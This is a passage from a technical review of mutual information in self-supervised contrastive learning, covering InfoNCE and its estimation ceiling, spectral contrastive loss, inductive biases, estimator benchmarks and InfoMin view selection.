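Here z1 and z2 are outputs for partner views, z and z′ are outputs for independently drawn views, and t is a positive constant. The first is small when partners lie close together, and the second when the outputs spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives M grows, the InfoNCE loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) E[z1·z2] + E_z log E_z′[ exp(z·z′/τ) ]

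Perfect alignment minimises the first term. Perfect uniformity minimises the second, where it is achievable.

The second term also estimates the outputs' negative entropy, so the formula resembles the entropy-plus-prediction bound behind the case for preservation. The two differ in the first term. If two encoders always send partner views to opposite points of the sphere, each output determines the other exactly. Their mutual information is then as high as if the points coincided, but their alignment is as bad as it can be.

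Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and found that the most accurate ones had low values of both losses. Training on the two losses alone gave 81.15% accuracy, against 80.46% for the best encoder trained with the contrastive loss alone. On ImageNet the two approaches were about equal (67.69% and 67.5%). On text, the two losses did worse than the contrastive loss at classifying film reviews (73.76% against 77.51%). In a more direct test, they started from an encoder trained with a poorly chosen temperature. Further training on only one of the two losses lowered its accuracy, while training on both raised it.

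### The graph of positive pairs

Alignment and uniformity do not explain why photographs of two different dogs should end up near each other, since the loss never treats them as a positive pair. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) explain this with a graph in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Every possible view is a point, and two views are connected if one image could produce both, weighted by the probability of that pair. Two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. If few edges cross between classes, each class forms one or more clusters in the graph.

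Spectral clustering, an older method, finds such clusters from the main eigenvectors of the graph's weight matrix. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a network can learn the same thing by minimising

L = −2 E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ]

where x and x⁺ are partners and x and x⁻ are independent views. Up to a constant, this loss is the error in approximating the normalised weight matrix by dot products of the network's outputs. With enough dimensions, the best outputs satisfy

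f(x)·f(x′) = p(x,x′) / (p(x) p(x′))

The right-hand side is the ratio of how often two views occur as partners to how often they would by chance. Mutual information averages the logarithm of this ratio over partners, giving a single number. The spectral loss trains the encoder to reproduce the ratio for every pair, so the outputs can vary little except by rotation, which doesn't affect a linear probe.

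In the toy graph, all views with the same shape are equally connected, and views with different shapes are not connected. The matrix has four eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are 0, so four output coordinates are enough to separate the shapes linearly. The scrambled code is not a solution because its dot products do not match the ratios.

HaoChen and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error of a linear probe by roughly α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. α is the error in predicting an image's label from one view, and ρ measures how hard it is to cut the graph into more pieces than it has natural clusters. The theorem requires the output to have more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters. It covers a linear classifier, whereas Tsai and colleagues' guarantee for compressed codes concerns only the amount of task information.

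### Two networks with the same loss

The theorem depends on views of different images overlapping. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that if no view could have come from two images, the loss does not favor placing images of the same class near each other. Shuffling a good encoder's outputs among the images leaves the loss the same or lower, but when the output has few dimensions compared with the number of images, some shuffle brings a linear classifier close to chance on a balanced two-class task. Such a shuffle also preserves the mutual information, the alignment and the uniformity, so the objection to mutual information applies equally to its proposed replacements. Without overlap, ρ in HaoChen and colleagues' bound is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

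Saunshi and colleagues built an artificial example in which each input is a list of +1s and −1s, a few of which determine the label. The augmentations shrink the other entries by a random factor but never change their signs, so the original input can always be recovered from an augmented view.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
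| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table but nearly perfect accuracy, because a linear map cannot represent the spurious solution. Assumptions like this that come with a network's design or training are called inductive biases.

A similar effect appears with real photographs. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that views of different images could no longer coincide. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which build in fewer assumptions about images, reached a much lower loss than a convolutional ResNet-18, but their features were nearly useless for classification. The ResNet did not use the extra pixels and classified well.

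It is less clear whether ordinary alterations also leave views without overlap. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class a view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This result does not settle the question, because HaoChen and colleagues' graph contains every image that could occur, and they had already noted that a graph built from a finite dataset would be nearly empty. The three designs behaved much alike with SimCLR's full set of alterations, and the differences grew when Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping.

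Later theory has taken the network into account. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, proved that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the sampled data do not meet a diversity condition, the contrastive loss alone cannot recover the data's underlying geometry, however much data there is.

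### A better estimate with the same features

If contrastive learning worked because it estimated mutual information accurately, a loss that gave better estimates should also give better features. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*. InfoNCE learns the ratio p(x,x′)/(p(x)p(x′)) only up to an unknown factor, which makes it a poor estimator of mutual information. Ryu and colleagues corrected this by adding a "none of these" option to the multiple-choice test, along with some questions for which it is the right answer. On Gaussian data, digit images and text, where the true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits, the corrected loss gave the most accurate estimates of the methods they compared.

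They then trained a ResNet-18 with each loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, under identical settings. Linear probe accuracy was 65.98% with ordinary InfoNCE, 65.74% with the corrected loss and 65.59% with a form of HaoChen and colleagues' spectral loss. Two variants of the corrected loss did worse, although in theory they have the same ideal solution. The variant with a single candidate per question reached 61.69%, and the one with a different scoring rule reached 4.33%. Ryu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from factorising the ratio into dot products, using many candidates and having a loss that is easy to optimise.

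The gap of 0.24 points between InfoNCE and its correction is too small to rank them, and the test covers one network on one dataset. The test is also weaker than it seems, because with a batch of 256 the extra questions have a weight of only 1/256 in the loss. Their main effect is to fix the scale of the ratio, which may hardly matter for a linear probe. The result is good evidence that accurate estimation is unnecessary, but weaker evidence about whether the information itself matters, since both losses push the network toward nearly the same solution.

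### Re-deriving the methods from information

Defenders of the information view can point to how much of the field it still organises. Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any critic T:

I(Z1;Z2) ≥ E_partners[ T(z1,z2) ] − log E_independent[ exp(T(z1,z2)) ]

The bound allows two ways of training. One updates both branches of the network together, as SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg do. The second holds one branch fixed while improving the other. Sabby and colleagues interpret BYOL this way, along with SimSiam, a similar method without a slowly moving target network. On this account, blocking the gradient optimises the bound in alternating steps. Expanding the second term to second order, with a dot product as the critic, gives a loss close to that of Barlow Twins.

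Sabby and colleagues argue that the prediction network in BYOL and SimSiam takes the place of the second term, which both methods lack. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the second term from an alternating method caused collapse, and adding a prediction network prevented it. SimSiam also collapsed without its prediction network, but it reached 88.43% when they trained it on the full bound, compared with 89.68% for the original.

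The derivation is looser than the paper's title suggests. The argument for alternating updates assumes that the first term is concave in the network's weights, which Sabby and colleagues acknowledge is not true of deep networks in general. Their test methods use cosine similarity as the critic, with no temperature, so the bound cannot exceed 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits. Saunshi and colleagues' test implies that two views of a CIFAR-10 image share about 12 bits, since either view is almost enough to pick out the image from 5,000. Training can therefore raise the bound to its maximum while leaving it far below the information that the views share.

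Sabby and colleagues also found that more information did not mean better features. Among the alternating methods, the one that optimised the bound directly had the highest estimated information on CIFAR-10, but its probe accuracy was 88.61%, against 91.28% for BYOL. They conclude that maximising information is necessary to prevent collapse but not sufficient for the best performance. Tschannen and colleagues had made a similar point.

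### What each side has to concede

Sceptics have to accept that information limits every decoder. Xu and colleagues proved that H_V(Y|Z), the best loss achievable with a restricted family of decoders V, is never lower than H(Y|Z). A strong enough decoder can read the colour from a scrambled code, but no decoder can recover it from a code that omits it. Mutual information does not change when a code is invertibly recoded, so it cannot rank two encoders that keep everything, but for the same reason it limits all decoders at once.

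Defenders of mutual information have to accept that performance with few labels may be far from this limit. A decoder that can undo a scrambling must learn how to do so from labelled examples. After an arbitrary shuffle of the kind Saunshi and colleagues describe, knowing one image's label does not help predict the labels of images with nearby outputs, so the decoder would need a label for almost every image. Explaining why the features are useful therefore requires something besides the amount of information, such as a simple critic, a suitable architecture or the geometry of the outputs.

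Compression can remove part of the problem. The scrambled toy code mixes the shape with the colour and the position, but an encoder that discards colour and position can't mix them in. Its code has only four values, one for each shape. A linear classifier with one output per shape can identify the shape wherever those four points lie, because choosing the nearest of several fixed points is a linear rule. The arrangement can still matter for other tasks. If the four shapes sit at the corners of a square and the task groups opposite corners together, no linear classifier gets more than three of the four right.

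## Can the information in a network be measured?

The toy codes have so few possible values that anyone can count their bits. A SimCLR encoder outputs 2,048 real numbers for each image, and nobody knows their distribution. Researchers on every side still support their arguments with numbers of bits, but nearly all of these are estimates. Some estimate a quantity that is infinite, and others cannot exceed a limit that depends only on the batch size.

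### Infinite, or the same for every network

For a deterministic encoder, H(R|X) is zero, so I(X;R) equals the entropy of R.

If R is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding it to 10 binary digits gives 1,024 equally likely values and an entropy of 10 bits. Each further digit adds one bit, and an exact real number has infinitely many digits, so its entropy is infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews attempts to measure information in trained classifiers and cites a proof that I(X;R) is infinite for continuous inputs and many common activation functions. Digital photographs are not strictly continuous, but they have so many possible values that Geiger treats them as if they were.

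The alternative is to treat the training set as the full distribution of images, with each image equally likely. Two different images almost never produce exactly the same 2,048 numbers, so R identifies the image, and I(X;R) is log₂ N for N images. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, that is about 20.3 bits. The result is the same for an untrained encoder and for the projector's output, Z. Every layer also has the same information about the labels, because each layer identifies the image and the image determines its label.

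Neither answer can show a network compressing its input. The problem is especially awkward for superfluous information, I(V1;Z1|V2), when the encoder is deterministic and the alterations vary continuously. If Z1 changes smoothly with the strength of the colour distortion, even slightly, its superfluous information is infinite, so an almost perfectly invariant encoder gets the same score as one that is not invariant at all.

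Some quantities stay finite. The information about a label cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most 10 bits for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Information is also finite in networks whose units take only a few values and in encoders with built-in noise. The information shared by the outputs for two views can be finite too, because the views are altered at random and so one output does not determine the other.

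### Bins, noise and noisy inputs

Researchers usually get a finite number for I(X;R) by changing the quantity they measure. The simplest way is binning, which divides the range of each output into intervals and computes the entropy of the interval indices.

Suppose an encoder turns each of the sixteen toy images into one number. It places the four shapes near 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the four images of each shape 0.1 apart. All sixteen outputs differ, so the code holds 4 bits. Bins of width 0.05 give the correct 4 bits, bins of width 1 give 2, and bins of width 10 give 0. If training shrinks all the outputs to a tenth of their size, the estimate with bins of width 1 drops from 2 bits to 0, although all sixteen outputs still differ and the code still holds 4 bits. Binned entropy therefore reflects how tightly the outputs cluster compared with the bin width.

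A second way is to add random noise to the output and measure I(X;R + noise). With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and N equally likely inputs, the result lies between two values of the expression

−(1/N) Σi log [ (1/N) Σj exp( −‖ri − rj‖² / (2s²) ) ]

The lower limit uses s = 2σ and the upper limit s = σ, where the noise level σ has the same role as the bin width. The formula depends on the outputs only through the distances between them. If all outputs coincide, both limits are 0. If all lie far apart compared with σ, both are log N. If the outputs form four tight, distant clusters of equal size, both are log 4.

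The random encoders of Federici and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues have finite information, and their noise is part of the network and shaped by training. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows how to bound this information from above and below. For an image x and a code z drawn from the encoder's distribution e(z|x), the method compares e(z|x) with its average over a batch of images. The mean logarithm of the ratio is a lower bound on the information if the batch average includes x, and an upper bound if it leaves x out. The upper bound is poor when the batch is too small. If someone adds noise to a deterministic network only to measure it, the same calculation describes the noisy version rather than the network in use.

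Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues put the randomness in the input instead, using a Gaussian cloud around each image. The information between the noisy input and the output is still infinite, because the network is deterministic, but the information that the output holds about which image the cloud surrounds is finite. An advantage over binning is that rescaling a layer does not change this quantity. However, clouds small enough for the method's linear approximation to hold will seldom overlap, and if they don't, the quantity is again close to log N.

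### The dispute over a compression phase

Confusion over these quantities led to a long argument about networks trained with labels. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small classifier with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units and the tanh activation, which squeezes its output between −1 and 1. They divided each unit's output range into 30 bins and plotted each layer's estimated information about the input against its estimated information about the label during training. The label information first rose quickly, and then the input information slowly fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the randomness of gradient descent makes a network compress its input, and that this compression helps it generalise to new data.

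Saxe and colleagues challenged each part of this in 2018, as Geiger recounts. They saw the same compression when they trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness, but none when they replaced tanh with ReLU. Training saturates tanh units, pushing their outputs toward −1 and 1, where they share a few bins, while ReLU outputs tend to grow and spread over more bins. Compression also did not track generalisation, since a tanh network that overfitted badly showed it and a linear network that generalised well did not.

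Goldfeld and colleagues then trained networks with built-in noise, which made the information finite. They found that it could fall and rise several times during training, and that it was low when the outputs had clustered. They consider binned entropy a good measure of this clustering. They also binned a convolutional network with only two bins per unit. The estimate stayed near log N in every layer, where N is the number of images, because the network had so many units that almost every image still had its own combination of bins.

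Other experiments did not settle the question in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's favour. Chelombiev and colleagues found that the input estimate rose and then fell in some randomly initialised networks, but did the reverse or did not change in others. Weight decay produced apparent compression even with ReLU. Nguyen and Choi trained networks of random binary units, for which they could calculate the information exactly. Both quantities rose throughout training, even when they added a penalty meant to encourage compression. Raj and colleagues did see compression in networks with binary weights and units, but it happened during fitting rather than in a separate phase.

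Geiger concludes that the compression in these plots is often compatible with outputs shrinking or clustering, and finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for it. Large convolutional networks that remain almost invertible on their data still classify well, so a fall in the estimate can't be necessary for good performance.

Compression measured with bins or added noise is evidence about the geometry of the representations, which is close to what the sceptics of mutual information wanted to study. A self-supervised method that pulls together views of the same input will nearly always lower a mutual information estimate made this way, whether or not the encoder has discarded any information.

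### Processing that seems to add information

Estimates of mutual information can violate the data processing inequality. In the toy example with shrunken outputs, bins of width 1 give 0 bits for R. If the projector multiplies R by ten, the same bins give 2 bits for Z, so the projector seems to have created information.

Schiemer and Ye found that layer width affected their estimates in a network whose third hidden layer had 2 units and whose fourth had 12. The estimate was higher for the fourth layer than for the third throughout training, because a wider layer offers more combinations of bins. Geiger advises against comparing information plots from different estimators, since they show different quantities under the same axis labels. Comparing a 2,048-number R with a 128-number Z is similarly risky even with one estimator, because width and scale change along with the information.

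Estimates of label information can also go wrong, and here it is easy to catch them. By Fano's inequality, if a classifier reads one of M equally likely classes from R with error rate e, then

I(Y;R) ≥ log M − h(e) − e log(M − 1)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1−e) log(1−e). Fang and colleagues estimated about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of a digit classifier that was right 96.93% of the time. Treating the ten digits as equally common, the inequality requires at least 3 bits. Geiger attributes such errors to a badly chosen noise level or too little data.

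### The ceiling on InfoNCE

InfoNCE seems to avoid these problems because it needs neither bins nor added noise and concerns the information that two outputs share. Van den Oord and colleagues used an approximation to derive it as a lower bound on mutual information, and Poole and colleagues proved the bound without the approximation.

Their proof starts from the NWJ bound, one of the two that Tschannen and colleagues used on the halves of digits. In natural logarithms, and for any positive function g,

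I(Z1;Z2) ≥ 1 + E_partners[ log g ] − E_independent[ g ]

Adding K − 1 unrelated images to the list of candidates does not change the information, so g may depend on them too. Let g be K times the probability that the network assigns to a candidate. When no candidate is the true partner, the K probabilities still add up to 1, so each averages 1/K and the last term is exactly 1. It cancels the first term and leaves

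I(Z1;Z2) ≥ log K − L

where L is the InfoNCE loss. The loss is an average of −log(probability), and a probability is at most 1, so L is never negative. The estimate therefore never exceeds log K, however much the two outputs share. In the earlier example with four candidates and a loss of 0.75 bits, the estimate is 1.25 bits.

It also falls short when log K is large enough. Two toy views share the 2 bits of their shape, so let the network compare views as well as anyone could. It can rule out every candidate with the wrong shape, but it cannot choose among those with the right one. If B of the negatives happen to have the same shape as the partner, the partner gets a probability of 1/(1+B). The best possible estimate is then

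log K − E[ log(1+B) ]

where B counts the matches among K − 1 negatives, each with a probability of 1/4. This gives 1.32 bits for K = 4, although log K is 2, and 1.97 bits for K = 64.

Ryu and colleagues state a general upper bound on the best estimate that comes out lower in this case, at 1.19 bits for K = 4 and 1.93 bits for K = 64. The direct calculation gives a higher value for each K, so neither number can be an upper bound. One step of their proof wrongly treats the average of a logarithm as at least as large as the logarithm of the average, when it is at most as large. In the toy case, their formula gives a lower bound on the best estimate. Their broader conclusion still holds because the best estimate is D_K, a divergence that compares K candidate lists at once. For any finite K, D_K is strictly less than the mutual information unless the mutual information is zero.

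With real images, the ceiling on the estimate matters more than how far the estimate falls below it. A SimCLR batch of 4,096 images gives 8,191 candidates for each match, which limits the estimate to 13 bits. If either view of an ImageNet training image is enough to pick that image out of 1.28 million, the two views share about 20 bits. Raising the ceiling to 20 bits would take a batch of about 640,000 images. With batches of 4,096, an encoder that finds every match gets an estimate of 13 bits even if its outputs share 20.

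Poole and colleagues measured the resulting error on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors, whose true mutual information has a formula. InfoNCE's error grew in step with the true value once its estimate reached the ceiling, even with the best possible critic. The NWJ bound had no such bias with that critic, but its estimates varied widely when the information was large and the batch small. The paper also introduced bounds between these two, with a ceiling of log(K/α) for α between 0 and 1. A smaller α raises the ceiling but increases the variance. None of the bounds was both accurate and stable when the mutual information was high.

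### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos proved that this difficulty extends beyond InfoNCE. Without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples can be larger than something on the order of log N.

The reason is easiest to see when the second variable is an exact copy of the first, so that their mutual information equals the first variable's entropy. Suppose N draws contain no repeats. The variable might have infinitely many values, but if it had only N² equally likely values, its entropy would be 2 log N bits and N draws would still avoid repeats about 61% of the time. A method that gave an estimate above 2 log N bits whenever there were no repeats would therefore be wrong too often for a variable with N² values. For 1.28 million draws, 2 log N is about 41 bits.

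This limit applies to guaranteed lower bounds. Some estimators without this guarantee can report larger values, but they may overestimate. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that any method that assumes nothing about the distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. In their example, one variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other records which of n equal segments the first falls in. The mutual information is log n, and seeing all n segments takes at least n samples, so each extra bit doubles the data required.

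Rounding errors also limit the measurement, however much data is available. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. A computer that stores ρ with an error of one part in a million therefore can't reliably distinguish values much above 9.5 bits.

### Estimators on data with known answers

To judge how far to trust an estimator, researchers need data whose true mutual information is known. Correlated Gaussians are the common choice, but they are unusually easy because their mutual information depends only on correlations. In 2023, Czyż and colleagues broadened the tests with a collection of distributions of varying complexity, all with known mutual information.

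In 2024, Lee and Rhee extended the tests to images and text by pairing items from the same class. If two different pictures show the same digit, chosen at random from ten, they share only the digit's identity, and their mutual information is log 10, or 3.3 bits. The toy views work the same way, with four shapes as the classes. The method requires that each picture reveal its class, and it tests only whether an estimator can find class information. Ryu and colleagues used this benchmark for the comparison in which their corrected loss did best. Their batches of 64 limited InfoNCE to 6 bits, but the corrected loss can exceed that limit because it learns the ratio itself.

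Foresti and colleagues built a larger test from two parts. In one, they start with a known dependence between two simple variables and then distort each variable separately with an invertible function, which leaves the information unchanged. In the other, they start with real images and choose which ones to pair. For example, they scale the brightness of digit images so that two images in a pair have related brightness levels. They compared three types of estimator:

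- Nearest-neighbour methods, such as KSG, work from distances between samples and need no training.
- Variational methods, such as MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, train a critic to tell true pairs from random ones.
- Generative methods, here MINDE, train a diffusion model of the data and derive the information from it.

The table gives the error of each estimate in bits, at the highest true value tested on each kind of image data. The CIFAR-10 rows use the outputs of a trained ResNet instead of pixels. "Slow" means the method exceeded the time limit.

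| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pixels, paired by class | 3.3 | slow | 0.6 | 2.0 | slow | 0.7 |
| Digit pixels, paired by brightness | 7.2 | slow | 3.3 | 5.0 | slow | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 16 numbers | 3.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 features, 512 numbers | 3.3 | slow | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | unstable |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate on data with one to three dimensions, where they also need the least computation. But WKL, a relative of KSG, failed on the 16-number features. Its error equalled the true value at every level, as it would if the method always returned zero. Variational methods did well on features but could not reach high values. MINDE reached much higher values than the others, though it tended to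 overestimate when data were scarce.

MINDE's estimates also changed under invertible recoding, which leaves mutual information unchanged. Foresti and colleagues tested it on two datasets, each pairing two 64-coordinate variables with 185 bits of mutual information between them. The second dataset was a recoding of the first that made each Gaussian coordinate uniform. MINDE estimated about 144 bits for the first and 72 bits for the second. An estimate this sensitive to the form of the data can change during training while the mutual information stays the same.

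The contrast between pixels and features suggests that the number of dimensions in the data matters less than whether the dependence runs through a few dimensions that the critic can pick out. The features have 512 numbers, nearly as many as the 784 pixels in the digit images, yet the variational methods had errors of a few hundredths of a bit. The paired items share only a class, which the ResNet has already made easy to find. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. The result then describes the compressed data, which, by the data processing inequality, can hold less information than the original.

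An estimate can be useful without being accurate in bits. Ryu and colleagues applied their corrected loss to the outputs of a protein language model to estimate how much more often each pair of proteins occurs together than chance would predict. They ranked pairs by this ratio to predict which proteins interact. A random interacting pair ranked above a random non-interacting one 80% of the time for enzymes called kinases and their targets, and 97% of the time for signalling molecules and their receptors. Ordinary InfoNCE can't provide this ranking because its ratio includes an unknown factor that may differ between proteins.

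### Entropy from a similarity matrix

Some researchers avoid estimating distributions altogether and compute an entropy-like score from similarities between outputs. Sánchez Giraldo, Rao and Príncipe developed the most widely used version, matrix-based entropy. Take N outputs r1 to rN and a similarity function k that equals 1 when it compares an output with itself. Cosine similarity is one choice, and a Gaussian function of distance is another. Build the N × N matrix A with entries

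Aij = k(ri, rj) / N

Its eigenvalues λ1 to λN are never negative for suitable similarity functions, and they add up to 1, so we can put them into the entropy formula as if they were probabilities:

S(A) = −Σi λi log λi

Other scores in the same family weight large eigenvalues more heavily. For a second set of outputs with matrix B, the joint score S(A,B) is the score of the matrix with entries N·Aij·Bij. The matrix-based mutual information is S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B), by analogy with Shannon's formula.

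The score equals Shannon entropy when the similarity k is 1 for images with the same code and 0 otherwise. For the toy images, an encoder that outputs the shape gives a matrix with four eigenvalues of 1/4 and the rest 0, so the score is 2 bits. An encoder that copies the image gives sixteen eigenvalues of 1/16, so the score is 4 bits. If all outputs are identical, the score is 0.

With graded similarity, the two quantities differ. If we write the whole toy image as four numbers, each +1 or −1, and use cosine similarity, the matrix has four eigenvalues of 1/4, and the score is 2 bits instead of 4. The scrambled version of this code, from which a linear classifier cannot recover shape, also scores 2 bits. If we triple the colour coordinate, the score falls to 1.21 bits, although the code still identifies every image. With cosine similarity, the score measures how evenly the outputs spread over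 the available directions, much like the effective rank that Kappiyath and colleagues report.

Matrix-based scores also violate the data processing inequality. An encoder that outputs the shape as two numbers, s1 and s2, scores 1 bit with cosine similarity. If a projector adds their product, s1·s2, as a third coordinate, the score rises to log 3, or 1.58 bits. The matrix-based information about the shape rises by the same amount if we treat any two labels as either identical or completely different. The true value is 2 bits before and after. Something similar happens in practice. Geiger notes that Wickstrøm and colleagues, using a kernel-based estimator, found a layer that apparently held more information about the labels than about the input, which is impossible for the real quantities.

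The score also has two upper limits. It can't exceed log N for N samples, so a batch of 256 images allows at most 8 bits. With cosine similarity, it also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of coordinates, which is 11 bits for a 2,048-number R and 7 bits for a 128-number Z. A Gaussian similarity removes the second limit, but its width then affects the score as a bin width would. Every encoder that separates its inputs scores log N if the Gaussian is very narrow, and every encoder scores close to 0 if it is very wide.

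Matrix-based entropy is still useful. It takes little compute, needs no trained critic, and summarises how outputs spread, which matters for collapse. However, results about this score do not carry over to Shannon information without further argument. This caveat applies to the proof in *Information Flow in Self-Supervised Learning* that Barlow Twins maximises a matrix-based mutual information, and to the scores that Ouyang and colleagues use to study projectors.

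### Which claims need a number

These problems most affect claims that depend on an absolute number of bits. For example, Sridharan and Kakade's guarantee allows the error rate to rise by √ε, so keeping the rise below one percentage point requires ε to be below 0.0001 bits. But the best variational estimates in Foresti and colleagues' table had errors of about 0.01 bits. It is equally hard to check that an encoder is minimal, because its superfluous information must be exactly zero.

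Other claims need only an ordering, for instance that an encoder holds less information late in training than early on, or that one encoder is more compressed than another. An estimate can support such claims if its bias is about the same on both sides of the comparison. That is plausible for two networks of the same design, measured at the same layer, with outputs on the same scale and estimates well below any ceiling. It is much less plausible when comparing R with Z, where the data processing inequality already gives the order and the dispute is over the size of the gap.

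Training needs only a direction in which to change the weights. Poole and colleagues tested how well the gradients of their bounds matched the true gradient in a simple Gaussian model. Bounds close to InfoNCE did best when the information and the batch were both small, and bounds close to NWJ did best when both were large. A loss can therefore measure information poorly and still change the weights in a useful direction, as the near-equal accuracy of InfoNCE and its corrected version also suggests.

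None of these objections apply to results that don't rely on an estimate. The inequalities on sufficient codes are theorems about Shannon information, and they hold even if that information can't be computed. Dubois and colleagues' compressor produces files whose average length is an upper bound on the information in the stored code.

A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on the information in a representation. By Fano's inequality, SimCLR's 69.3% accuracy on the ImageNet probe implies that its representation holds at least 6 of the 10 bits that specify a class. If a probe names one of two equally common colours correctly 90% of the time, the representation holds at least 0.53 bits about colour. Low accuracy doesn't show that information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that is present, as it does in the scrambled toy code.

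## Do two views share everything a later task needs?

Compression is safe only if the multi-view assumption holds, meaning that either view alone carries nearly everything a later task needs. Nobody can check this directly on photographs, because estimates of I(Y;V1|V2) are too rough. Researchers instead vary the loss or how they alter the images, and record which later tasks improve and which get worse.

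Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and newer methods, such as those in Kappiyath and colleagues' 2026 comparison, have scored higher. The older experiments remain useful because they compare runs that differ in one or a few known ways.

### The smallest overlap that still serves the task

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, asked which views would be best if the designer knew the task Y in advance. Their InfoMin proposition gives the answer as

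min I(V1;V2) subject to I(V1;Y) = I(V2;Y) = I(X;Y)

Each view must keep all the information in the image about the task, and the two views should otherwise share as little as possible. This result assumes minimal sufficient encoders, for which the choice of views determines what the representation contains.

The table applies this to the toy images. One task is to name the shape in the original image, and the other is to name its colour. All amounts are in bits.

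| Features the alteration redraws | I(V1;V2) | A view's information about the shape | A view's information about the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Position | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour and position | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shape and position | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best choice is to redraw colour and position for the shape task, and shape and position for the colour task. The second choice would be useless for the shape task.

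Tian and colleagues describe the ideal as a sweet spot where I(V1;V2) equals I(X;Y). Noisy labels can make that point unreachable. Suppose a label names the toy shape correctly nine times in ten and otherwise names one of the other three at random. The image then holds 1.37 bits about the label. A view must show the shape to keep all 1.37 bits, but two views that show the shape share at least 2 bits, which is more than the sweet spot allows.

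If the proposition is right, accuracy should first rise and then fall as the views share less. Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of 64-pixel patches from high-resolution photographs, offset diagonally by 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two sets of small images, STL-10 and CIFAR-10, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy also rose and then fell as they strengthened the cropping or the colour distortion. The best cropping setting allowed crops as small as 20% of the image.

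The horizontal axis of these curves is an InfoNCE estimate, which depends on the network. Within each plot, Tian and colleagues varied only the views, so the order of the points is more trustworthy than their values in bits.

Accuracy does not depend only on how much information the views share. Another experiment used a small invertible network to recode the colours of each pixel. The recoded channels were split between two views, and the network was adjusted to minimise the information that InfoNCE could detect between them. The table gives the STL-10 accuracy of encoders trained on these views. YDbDr is a colour space that separates brightness from colour.

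| How the views were made | From RGB | From YDbDr |
|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 81.5% | 86.6% |
| Recoded to share as little as possible | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Recoded to share little but keep class information | 86.0% | 87.0% |

Without labels, the recoding usually removed too much, and results varied from run to run. The version in the last row used 5,000 labels to keep class information in both views. InfoMin therefore worked best with labels for the later task, and self-supervised training normally doesn't have those labels.

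To apply the principle, Tian and colleagues added stronger alterations to the usual set, including one that shuffles pieces of the image like a jigsaw. After 200 epochs of training, their ResNet-50 reached 70.1% on the ImageNet probe, against 67.5% for MoCo v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. After 800 epochs it reached 73.0%. The recipe also detected objects slightly better than MoCo v2 on Pascal VOC, with an average precision of 57.6 against 57.0. Because the recipe changed several things at once, these gains are weak evidence that reducing the information shared between views caused the improvement.

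### When one shared feature crowds out another

Even if the views share everything a task needs, the encoder may not learn it. Tian and colleagues showed this with videos of a handwritten digit moving in front of a photograph. The first view was a series of past frames. The second was a later frame, built to share only chosen features with the first: the digit's identity, its position or the background. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen encoder for each of three tasks.

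| Features the views share | Error, naming the digit | Error, naming the background | Error, locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |
| Trained with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 pixels |

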